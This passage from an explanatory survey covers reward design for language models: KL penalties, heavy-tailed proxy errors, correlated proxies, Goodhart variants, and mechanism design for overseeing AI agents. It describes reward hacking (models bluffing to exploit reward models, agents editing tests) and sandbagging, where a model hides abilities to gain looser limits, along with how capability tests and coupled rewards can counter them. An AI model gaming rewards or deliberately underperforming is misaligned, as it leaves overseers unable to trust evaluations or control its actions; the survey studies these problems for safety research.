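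About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including desired content, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The result resembles multi-task pay, where agents neglect skills that aren't tested. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since they did not change the rubrics to test the cause. They also ran each configuration only once.

Judges that reason before scoring help somewhat. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares 1.7-billion-parameter judges that reason with ones that don't. Both kinds eventually gave very high scores to the models they trained. A much larger judge's scores for those models fell during training, but they fell less when the small judge reasoned.

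Lambert describes the same pattern in practical training runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. A developer therefore needs another signal for when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found one that requires no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap stopped narrowing within 100 training steps of the peak in the reference score. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes two other remedies: dropping some criteria at random at each training step and repairing faulty rubrics before training starts.

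### A KL penalty as a weak incentive

With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Halving λ therefore has the same effect as doubling every score.

Suppose a reference model gives vague answers 70% of the time, sound answers 29% and confident bluffs 1%, and only sound answers have any value. A reward model that responds to confidence gives vague answers a score of 0, sound answers 1 and bluffs 2.

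| Penalty λ | Vague | Sound | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| ½ | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| ¼ | 2% | 34% | 64% |

A moderate incentive more than doubles the share of sound answers, while a strong one mostly produces bluffs. In the theory of multi-task pay, an employer keeps a bonus small so that workers' own inclinations still lead them to do the unmeasured tasks. A KL penalty relies on the reference model's existing behavior in the same way, so how well it works depends on how good that behavior is.

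*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the score into an accurate part and a spurious part. The penalty divides both parts by the same λ, so it can't change their relative size. Similarly, in the linear pay model, the pay rate determines how hard the agent works but not where it directs its effort.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage without repairing the proxy. It also notes that some large training runs for reasoning models now omit the penalty.

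### When rare errors are very large

A KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the model very close to the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it fails depends on how often the proxy's errors are very large. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows.

Suppose the proxy overrates the reference model's answers by more than *x* with probability 1/*x*³, a heavy-tailed error. If training raises this probability to 10/*x*, the average proxy score rises by roughly 10 or more. The table compares the KL divergence in this case with the KL divergence for a light-tailed error, where the original probability is exp(−*x*).

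| Error *x* | New probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

When the learned reward's errors are heavy-tailed, the model can get the same gain in score at an ever smaller penalty by exploiting rarer and larger errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any average score and any positive KL divergence from the reference model, however small, some policy reaches that score within that divergence. Such a policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time, so it is hardly any more useful unless the true reward is heavy-tailed too.

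They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself light-tailed with no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in the bluffing example. No error there is larger than 2, but the overrated answers are the worthless ones, so weakening the penalty eventually does harm.

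Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text whose score from the larger model would be too high. Producing the best such text in 1% of outputs would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These reward models were small, and other sources of reward could have heavier tails. A developer can avoid the problem of heavy tails by capping the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which rules out unlimited gains in score for a broad class of heavy tails.

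### How far to trust a correlated proxy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) work out how far a designer can rely on a proxy that tracked the true reward in past behaviour. They call a proxy correlated if its correlation with the true reward, ρ, is positive across the situations and actions that a reference policy produces.

In one simulation, self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed correlates with shorter journey times. But a policy that maximises average speed makes the self-driving cars block the entry ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

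Their main theorem gives a minimum for the gain in true reward:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ

Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the ratio of the new to the old frequency of each action in each situation, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1.

The proof splits the proxy into ρ times the true reward and an error. Under the reference policy, the error is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average error by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Subtracting this maximum shift from the proxy gain and dividing by ρ gives a lower bound on the true gain. For example, if ρ is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation,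 but a proxy gain of 0.6 or less does not guarantee any improvement.

The theorem suggests maximising the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. A more accurate proxy needs a weaker penalty. Any policy that scores higher than the reference policy on this objective also earns more true reward, although there may be no such policy.

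The χ² penalty discourages rare behaviour much more strongly than a KL penalty does. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² rises from about 100,000 to 10 million between the two rows, while the KL divergence falls. The χ² penalty also covers the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it chooses, which matters for agents because small changes in action can add up over many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the reference policy scored −72.6 on the true reward, and unrestricted training on the proxy scored −599. Training with the usual KL penalty on actions scored −73.4, and training with the χ² penalty scored −47.6.

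The χ² penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was much smaller for a chatbot, where each answer is a single action. The χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method at its best penalty strength, which a designer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess. The formula for λ doesn't remove the need to guess, because ρ also depends on the true reward.

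### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal:

- **Regressional:** the measure is the goal plus noise, so choosing high values also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** optimisation reaches extreme cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better from data in which none are too long.
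- **Causal:** intervening on the measure doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher raises students' marks by altering them.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with other aims exploits the measure. In a well-known story, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

Regressional effects alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

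variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

points of true reward. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The true reward is then lower than the proxy suggests, but it never falls as the proxy rises. With heavy-tailed noise, the expected true reward can sink back to its starting level.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. They associate extremal effects with β and regressional effects with α, but did not measure the two separately. They expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data.

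They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, which is what they meant by adversarial effects. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category is broader and includes cases where someone gives an agent an incentive and the agent's efforts push the measure to an extreme. That definition covers the reinforcement learning results but not the best-of-*n* results, although the reward model fails for the same reason in both. Editing the tests is a clearer adversarial case because the agent interferes with the measurement itself.

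### Elicitation limits and Goodhart failures

Elicitation limits and Goodhart failures can each occur without the other. The limits in earlier sections apply to every reward the designer can write using the available features, however strongly the agent optimises it. A Goodhart failure is specific to one reward and can get worse as the agent optimises that reward more strongly.

The reading list from earlier, where mechanism design counts 0.6 towards each broad topic, can illustrate a limit without a Goodhart failure. The designer values a list at √*x*₁ + √*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the shares of complexity theory and macroeconomics. The even mix is best, with a value of 1.41, but no reward on the two broad topics can elicit it. Suppose the model's default list is all mechanism design and the designer rewards only computer science theory. As optimisation gets stronger, the model replaces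 mechanism design with complexity theory, which raises the proxy from 0.6 to 1 and the true value from 0 to 1. More optimisation never lowers the true value, but the model still never produces the even mix.

The bluffing model shows a Goodhart failure without a limit. Suppose the designer can also check citations, and only sound answers pass. The original reward gives this check no weight, so the share of bluffs approaches 100% as the penalty weakens. If passing the check adds 2 points, sound answers score 3, bluffs 2 and vague answers 0, so the share of sound answers approaches 100% instead.

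In the second case, the designer could also have kept the original reward and stopped at a moderate penalty, which gave 63% sound answers. Neither remedy would make the even reading list the model's best choice, which requires a narrower feature or a way to combine several outputs.

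## Adding rewards to an agent that already has preferences

A KL penalty gives a language model something like preferences, because the penalty favours text the reference model is already likely to write. The designer's reward is then only part of what the model maximises. Researchers have studied what a principal should add to an agent's existing objective, first for agents in general and more recently for language models.

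### A limited budget for bonuses

*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) studies how a teacher with a limited number of gold stars should use them to improve a student's habits. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work. In an MDP, or Markov decision process, an agent chooses actions in a series of situations, and each action earns a reward and affects which situation comes next.

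The principal and the agent have separate reward functions for the same actions. The principal moves first and adds bonuses to particular actions in particular situations, up to a total budget of *B*. The agent then picks the policy that maximises its own reward plus the bonuses, and the principal receives the value of that policy under the principal's reward function. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game.

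One of the paper's examples is a navigation app meant to get drivers to try less-used roads. The table applies the figures from a more abstract example to three routes a driver could take.

| Route | Worth to the driver | Worth to the app | Smallest bonus that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 2 |

With a budget of 1, the app does best by offering 1 for route B. The driver is then indifferent between A and B and, by assumption, breaks ties in the principal's favor. A tiny extra bonus would make this assumption unnecessary. A budget of 1.9 is no better than a budget of 1, because the driver won't take route C for a bonus of less than 2.

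When actions have deterministic results, a principal with budget *B* can induce a policy if and only if the agent values it at most *B* less than its favourite policy. With a large enough budget, the principal can therefore induce any policy. Unlike the teacher in the classroom, who could reward only marks, the principal here can reward the wanted action itself, so the only obstacle is the size of the budget.

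An AI designer gives up nothing by awarding reward points, so a budget needs some other justification. Both papers also rule out fines, although designers of AI systems can subtract points as easily as they add them. This assumption matters because a fine that deters the agent is never collected, so a principal who could threaten unlimited fines would hardly need a budget.

### Deciding which actions to pay for

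Even when the principal knows the agent's preferences exactly, finding the best bonuses is NP-hard. Suppose an agent will face one of three equally likely situations. It does nothing by default in each, and the principal wants it to act. Getting it to act takes bonuses of 6, 5 and 5, the actions are worth 9, 7 and 7 to the principal, and the budget for all three is 10. The first action offers the most value per unit of bonus, but rewarding it leaves too little for either of the others. The principal does better to reward the other two, which are worth 14 together. Choosing which actions to reward is a knapsack problem, like choosing the most valuable items to pack under a weight limit.

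The budget in this example covers every bonus, even though the agent can collect at most one of them. Zhang and Parkes instead limit the total the agent can expect to collect, and their version is also NP-hard. They used a mixed integer programme, an optimisation method that handles yes-or-no choices, to solve cases with up to about 20 situations and five actions.

The difficulty comes from choosing among policies. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) shows that a linear programme can find the bonuses if the principal already knows which policy to induce.

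Ben-Porat and colleagues found efficient approximations for two kinds of problem that are still NP-hard to solve exactly. In the first, chance may affect what follows an action, but each situation can be reached in only one way, so the possible futures form a tree. Their algorithm works backwards from the ends of the tree, recording the best result for each amount of budget. This works because the smallest sufficient bonuses leave the agent's total reward unchanged, as they did for the driver, so bonuses later in the tree don't alter the bonus needed earlier. If the principal exceeds the budget by a small percentage, it gets at least as much as it would from the best plan within the budget.

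In the second kind, different routes can lead to the same situation, but each action always has the same outcome. The algorithm rounds all rewards to multiples of a small number ε and lists the combinations of agent's and principal's totals that no other policy beats on both. From those where the agent gives up no more reward than the budget, it picks the best one for the principal. Over *H* steps, the overspending and the shortfall from the best result are each at most *H*ε. With five steps and ε = 0.01, each is at most 0.05.

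### A base model's habits as preferences

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order of moves to language models. The designer first chooses a reward model, and the language model responds by maximising the reward minus a KL penalty. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this objective originated in control theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty is usually meant to keep the model near the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

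For a single prompt, let *p*₀(*y*) be the base model's probability of output *y*, *r*(*y*) the reward and λ the strength of the penalty. The language model chooses new probabilities *p*(*y*) to maximise

average of *r*(*y*) − λ × average of log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*))

where both averages are over the outputs it will produce. Splitting the logarithm gives an equivalent form:

average of [*r*(*y*) + λ log *p*₀(*y*)] + λ × entropy of *p*

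The term λ log *p*₀(*y*) corresponds to the driver's own preference for a route, and *r*(*y*) to the bonus. The entropy term, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, makes the model's response to the bonus gradual. Without it, the model would always produce the output with the highest sum of the first two terms, and a bonus would again have either full effect or none.

To see why the response rule used earlier is the best one, write it as

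*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/λ) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = λ log(*q*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) + λ log *Z*. When we substitute this into the objective, *p*₀ cancels, leaving

λ log *Z* − λ × (KL divergence of *p* from *q*)

The first term doesn't depend on *p*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when *p* = *q*, so *q* is the unique best response. An appendix to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the same rearrangement.

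### When the true value is the wrong reward

Suppose a base model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. The good answer is worth 1, the bad one is worth 0, and λ is 1. If the designer uses these true values as the reward, the probability of the good answer becomes

0.1*e* / (0.1*e* + 0.9) ≈ 0.23

The model still gives the bad answer more than three quarters of the time, although the reward ranks the answers correctly. In general, the reward multiplies the odds of the good answer by exp(*r*/λ). Raising the odds from 1:9 to 9:1 multiplies them by 81, which takes a reward of log 81, or about 4.4.

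| Reward for the good answer | Probability of the good answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 (true value) | 23% | 0.07 |
| 2.2 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 4.4 | 90% | 1.76 |
| 6.8 | 99% | 2.22 |

Wang and colleagues use nearly the same numbers for a model that, before rewards are added, gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Rewards equal to those values produce the neutral answer 23% of the time, while rewards of 0 for the left-leaning answer and 3 for the neutral one produce it 69% of the time.

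Using the true value as the reward falls short because the designer and the model maximise different things. Wang and colleagues' designer cares only about the value of the answers, while the model is also penalised for moving away from its base behaviour. If the designer objected to that movement exactly as strongly as the model is penalised for it, the true value would be the best possible reward, because the model would then maximise the designer's own objective. Exaggerating the reward therefore makes sense only if the penalty is stronger than the designer's reasons for keeping the model close to the base.

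A developer who can change the penalty could instead keep the true values and reduce λ from 1 to about 0.23, which has the same effect as a reward of 4.4. With only two answers, a weaker penalty can achieve anything that exaggeration can.

### The best reward within a bound

With more than two outputs, the designer can also change the relative sizes of the rewards. Wang and colleagues keep λ fixed and let the designer give each output any reward between 0 and a bound *B*. They prove that the best choice gives *B* to every output whose value is above a threshold and 0 to every output below it.

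To see why, consider a small increase in one output's reward. That output becomes more likely, and all the others become less likely by the same proportion. This raises the average value exactly when the output is worth more than the current average. The designer should therefore raise the reward of every above-average output to *B* and lower the rest to 0. For each prompt, the threshold equals the average value that results from using that threshold.

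Suppose a model's answers are weak, sound or excellent, with values of 0, 1 and 2. Let λ be 1 and *B* be 2. The table lists rewards in the same order.

| Rewards | Weak | Sound | Excellent | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0.32 |
| (0, 1, 2), the true values | 44% | 47% | 9% | 0.66 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 62% | 25% | 13% | 0.51 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 24% | 71% | 5% | 0.81 |

The best reward treats sound and excellent answers alike, even though the designer prefers excellent ones. Excellent answers are so rare in the base model that giving them extra reward achieves little, while sound answers are common enough for rewards to work well. Both kinds of answer are worth more than the threshold of 0.81.

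In practice, the designer doesn't know the average over all possible outputs, so Wang and colleagues sample ten answers from the base model, score them, and search for the threshold by repeatedly halving an interval. They also replace the jump at the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, because otherwise a tiny difference in score could change an answer's reward from 0 to *B*.

### Exaggerated errors

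The designer usually has only a proxy for value, and exaggerating the proxy also exaggerates its mistakes. In the last example, suppose the answers that seem excellent are bluffs, which the reward model scores at 2 but which are worth nothing. The designer could multiply all the scores by 1.5 or use the threshold reward. Both move the model about equally far from the base, with a KL divergence of 0.45.

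| Rewards | Share of bluffs | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.5, 3) | 17% | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 5% | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Multiplying the scores achieves a higher average score, because no reward can do better at a given KL divergence than some multiple of the scores. The threshold reward is best when rewards must lie between 0 and *B*. Under that restriction, the odds of one output against another can change by a factor of at most exp(*B*/λ), however much the reward model overrates it. This limit helps here because the most overrated answers are also the rarest.

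The protection depends on a small bound. If *B* rises to 6, the best threshold for the scores rises to about 1.8, so only the bluffs get a reward. Their share reaches 89%, and the average true value falls to 0.03. The designer can't use the theorem to choose the bound, because it treats the scores as the true value. Wang and colleagues choose *B* by testing several values on separate prompts.

They also limit the exaggeration in two ways that the theorem does not require. When the sampled answers to a prompt have similar scores, they lower the bound for that prompt so that trivial differences don't produce large rewards. They also cap exp(*B*/λ) at 2 when computing the threshold, which lowers the threshold and spreads the reward over more answers. Without the cap, exp(*B*/λ) would be about 1,800 for *B* = 15 and λ = 2, which are typical of their settings.

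A separate test supports bounding the reward. Wang and colleagues steered Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B with increasingly strong rewards, and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with the unsteered model's. With unbounded rewards, the reward model's scores rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good fell below 40%. Capping the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) at 2 gave lower scores but prevented this decline. The unbounded results follow the same pattern as the over-optimisation curves, although steering never changes the language model's weights.

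The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the test result. It limits the KL divergence to *TB*/λ, where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer. For 128 tokens, with *B* = 15 and λ = 2, the limit is 960, whereas choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a KL divergence of 10.

### Tests on language models

The main experiments use inference-time alignment, which steers a model as it writes each token, without changing its weights. Wang and colleagues added their shaped rewards to two existing methods, ARGS and controlled decoding. ARGS uses a reward model to score the text so far with each likely next token added. Controlled decoding trains a separate network to predict the final score from a partial answer.

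The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP, a collection of Reddit posts. An open reward model stood in for the user's true values. The baselines were the unsteered model, the unshaped reward, and two simple rescalings, one using the minimum and maximum of the sampled scores and the other using their mean and standard deviation. The table gives average scores over 1,000 test prompts.

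| Model and prompts | Method | Unsteered | Unshaped reward | Better rescaling | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | Controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, SHP | ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, SHP | Controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.37 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
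| Llama, SHP | ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 |

The shaped reward scored highest every time, with similar diversity and coherence. It also scored highest with the larger Gemma 2 27B, at −6.31 against −6.80 for the unshaped reward. The Llama results leave out controlled decoding because that method failed to improve on the unsteered model even without shaping.

The shape of the reward seems to matter as well as the bound. For Qwen on SHP with controlled decoding, capping the reward gave 2.96, below the 3.10 from the unshaped reward. Using the average sampled score as the threshold gave 3.18, and the full method gave 3.37. However, the full method had two settings to tune, while the unshaped reward had only one, its overall strength.

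GPT-4 judged the shaped answers at least as good as the unshaped ones in 66.8% of comparisons on average. This figure counts ties as successes, so it doesn't show how often the shaped answers were better. If 30% of comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each score 65%.

The threshold theorem also assumes that the model samples from the adjusted probabilities, but the experiments use greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest value of log *p*₀ + reward/λ. This removes the entropy term, so the model chooses each token the way the driver chooses a route. If one token has a base probability of 90% and another 10%, the model picks the less likely token only when its reward advantage exceeds about 2.2λ. The shaped rewards work well in practice, but the results don't directly test the theorem.

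The same reward model steered the agent and scored its answers, so higher scores could partly reflect that model's errors. Wang and colleagues checked this by steering with one reward model and scoring with another. The shaped reward still did best in all three combinations they tried, but the gain varied. When UltraRM steered and a Llama-based model scored, shaping added 0.31 to the average score. When a Qwen-based model steered and UltraRM scored, it added only 0.06. UltraRM and the Llama-based model disagreed on 31% of pairs of answers, while the Qwen-based model and UltraRM disagreed on 40%. This may explain the smaller gain, though the two tests also used different decoding methods and scoring scales.

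## Rewarding an agent whose preferences and abilities are unknown

A navigation app that knows how a driver values each route can calculate the smallest bonus that will change the driver's choice. The designer of an AI system rarely knows a trained model this well. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask what a designer can achieve without knowing what the agent wants, can do or knows.

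### What the agent reports

They call the full description of an agent its type. This covers its preferences, the actions it can take, and its information about the world. The agent knows its type and the designer doesn't. The designer commits to a set of rules, and then:

1. The agent sends a report about its type.
2. The designer's mechanism replies with a recommended plan.
3. The agent learns something about the situation and acts.
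4. The agent gets its own payoff from the action plus a reward, which can depend on what it reported.

An agent's report can be a statement, a score on a capability test, or its behaviour during a trial deployment. The model also assumes that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. For example, an AI model can deliberately fail problems it is able to solve, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its abilities.

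The revelation principle simplifies the designer's search. Whatever a set of rules can achieve, the designer can also achieve by asking the agent for its type, recommending a plan, and setting rewards so that the agent does best by being honest and following the plan. Once the agent states its type, the designer works out what that type would have done under the original rules and recommends it. Lying can't benefit the agent, because it would only lead to another type's plan, which the agent could have chosen under the original rules but didn't.

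Because the agent acts after it reports, the rewards must also deter it from misreporting and then deviating from the plan. For example, an agent might pretend to be weak, gain the freedom given to weak agents, and then ignore the plan.

### Which behaviour rewards can produce

Suppose an agent is either careful or reckless. The designer wants a careful agent to work alone and a reckless one to ask for approval first. The table shows how much each type values each option without a reward.

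| Type | Working alone | Asking first |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 3 |
| Reckless | 4 | 0 |

No single pair of rewards will get the careful agent to work alone and the reckless agent to ask. The careful agent will work alone only if the reward for working alone is at least 2 higher than the reward for asking, and the reckless agent will ask only if the reward for asking is at least 4 higher than the reward for working alone.

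When two types can each claim to be the other, designers can get the behaviour they want only if swapping roles would not raise the types' combined payoff. Here, swapping raises it from 1 to 7. With more types, the same must hold for every cycle in which each type takes the next one's role.

Suppose the reckless agent is more capable and can pass a test that the careful one can't. The designer can pay 4 to an agent that passes the test and then asks first, and let an agent that fails work alone. The reckless agent does equally well either way, and the careful one can't claim the payment. If the careful agent is the more capable one, a payment of 2 for passing the test and working alone has the same effect. In both cases, the designer can elicit the wanted behaviour because only the more capable agent can imitate the other.

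Bergemann and colleagues' full condition applies the swapping test twice, because the agent also learns something after it reports. First, reshuffling a type's planned actions among the things it might learn must not raise that type's total payoff. Second, a cycle of false reports must not raise the types' combined payoff, even if each type chooses its best action after lying. When the lists of types and actions are finite, a linear programme can check a given plan efficiently, but finding the best plan is harder.

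### When asking about ability helps

AI companies already base a model's level of access on its scores in safety evaluations. To study this practice, Bergemann and colleagues suppose that the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the agent observes θ. The designer loses (*a* − θ)² from action *a*, while the agent prefers the action θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. An agent's capability is the highest action it can take. The designer knows how bias varies with capability and can cap the agent's actions at a level that depends on its test result.

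The table applies their formulas to two equally likely agents with capabilities of 0.8 and 1. One has a bias of 0.4 and the other 0.1.

| More biased agent | Ideal caps (weaker, stronger) | Best workable caps |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| Stronger | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.71 for both |

If the weaker agent is more biased, a test works as well as knowing the agent's type, because only the stronger agent can pass it and get the looser cap. If the stronger agent is more biased, the ideal caps would give it an incentive to fail the test, so the designer can do no better than a single cap for both. Likewise, across a whole range of capabilities, tests work perfectly when bias falls with capability and are useless when bias rises with it. If only agents of middling capability are badly biased, the designer can group some types under one cap and loosen it for those that prove more capable.

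The futility result depends on the designer being able to set only caps. When an agent with bias *b* chooses θ, it would gain at a rate of 2*b* by raising its action, so a reward that falls by 2*b* per unit of action makes θ its best choice. In the second row, the designer could use such a reward to correct each agent's bias and add a bonus of 0.35 for passing the test. The stronger agent would then pass, and the designer's average loss would fall from 0.047 to 0.001. The remaining loss comes from actions the weaker agent can't take.

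The bonus would fail if both agents could pass the test and differed only in bias. The more biased agent would need a bonus of at least 0.38 to accept its heavier correction, but any bonus above 0.22 would lead the less biased one to claim it too. Rewards for one agent's actions can't fully correct a bias that the designer doesn't know and can't test for, but a second agent can help.

### Coupling two agents' rewards

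Suppose two agents each choose an action, and the designer wants both to choose θ. The designer doesn't know either agent's bias, but knows that if one is biased upwards, the other is biased downwards by an amount determined by the first agent's bias. Bergemann and colleagues make each agent's reward depend on the difference between the two actions.

In the simplest case, the biases are equal and opposite, and the formula reduces to a penalty for disagreement. With a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions, agents with biases of 0.2 and −0.2 choose θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02. This cuts the designer's loss by 99%. A stronger penalty can bring the actions as close to θ as the designer likes, but they never equal θ exactly.

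When the biases don't cancel out, a plain penalty would lead the agents to agree on a wrong action. The general formula avoids this by using the difference between the actions to infer the difference between the biases. Combined with the known relationship between the biases, this difference determines both of them, and the reward corrects each one. The agents act only once and at the same time.

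The designer has to be right about how the agents' biases are related. If both agents in the example had a bias of 0.2, both would choose θ + 0.2 and neither would incur a penalty. Two copies of one model would probably behave like this, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites evidence that distinct models also make correlated errors when they are similar. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how best to couple rewards when the biases have no known relationship.

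### A menu of rewards for a weaker overseer

An overseer that cannot do a task may still be able to tell how the agent doing it is biased, perhaps by reading the agent's reasoning. In the model, the overseer knows the agent's bias but not θ, and has its own bias *w*. The human can allow the overseer to approve or reject the agent's involvement, to choose which actions to permit, or to choose any reward. If the overseer rejects the agent, the action is fixed at ½.

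More power lets the overseer correct the agent more precisely, but towards the overseer's own preference. An overseer that can choose rewards freely makes the agent choose θ + *w*. Suppose *w* is 0.1, and the agent has a bias of 0.3 with some probability and none otherwise. By the paper's formulas, simple approval is best for the human when the probability of bias is below 9%, control over permissions is best between 9% and 12%, and control over rewards is best above 12%.

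The human can do better still by offering the overseer a menu with one reward schedule for each bias the agent might have. For actions between 0 and 1, the reward in each schedule falls at the rate that corrects the bias it is designed for. Each schedule also allows one action far above 1 and one far below 0, and forbids all other actions. The human sets the rewards for these two actions so that the agent takes the higher one only when it would otherwise want to exceed 1, and the lower one only when it would otherwise want to go below 0.

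For example, suppose the agent's bias is 0.4, the overseer's is 0.1, and the extreme actions are 1.6 and −0.6. The overseer could try to give the agent the overseer's own bias by choosing the schedule for a bias of 0.3, but the agent would then choose 1.6 whenever θ was above 0.9. This would raise the overseer's average loss from 0.01 to 0.03, so the overseer chooses the correct schedule and the agent chooses θ. To set the extreme actions far enough out, the human needs to know only an upper limit on the overseer's bias.

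The menu deals with a biased overseer but not a mistaken one. If the overseer sincerely estimates the agent's bias at 0.35, the agent jumps to 1.6 whenever θ is above 0.95. The human's average loss is then about 0.022, nine times the loss from the same mistake without the extreme actions. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that supervisors of AI agents can't count on easy checks or honest disclosure, which makes such mistakes more likely. The overseer's quality also matters in Ray's model in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (2025), where it is efficient to match the best AI supervisors with the best AI workers.

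### Unlimited rewards and exact responses

Some of these results need very large rewards, and one result about peer scoring depends on them entirely. Each agent reports its type, which now includes its beliefs about the other agents. The designer scores the report by how well those beliefs predict what the others report, using a rule that gives honest reports the highest expected score. The designer then multiplies the score until it outweighs anything an agent could gain by lying, adds a reward that cancels the agent's own preferences, and forbids every unwanted action. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can produce any plan the agents can carry out, as long as different types have different beliefs and the designer knows what each type believes.

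The multiplier has to be at least the largest possible gain from lying divided by the squared distance between the types' beliefs. If one type thinks a peer is 50% likely to be aligned and another thinks 51%, deterring a lie that would gain 1 point takes a multiplier of 5,000. KL penalties and reward caps limit how far such large rewards can change a model. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) studies a designer who can only score an agent and decide whether to approve it. It notes that this designer can't use transfers between the parties, a standard way to make honesty the agent's best choice.

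Peer scoring has some experimental support in a more modest role, ranking language models' answers for training. Bergemann and colleagues describe work by Qiu and colleagues in which training on these rankings recovered most of the accuracy that deceptive fine-tuning had removed.

The agents also have to respond to rewards as the theory predicts. In the coupled example, if the second agent ignores its reward and stays at θ − 0.2, the first agent moves from θ + 0.2 to about θ − 0.13 to reduce the disagreement. The result about caps relies on a much weaker assumption, that the agent prefers more freedom to less.

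*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) points out that the framework is also static. When an agent acts repeatedly, how it expects to be treated later is also an incentive.

### Rewards based on coarse features

The examples above assume that the designer can measure the agent's action exactly, without relying on proxies. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can depend only on what the evaluator can identify, and they cite separate work by Koh on coarsely measured actions.

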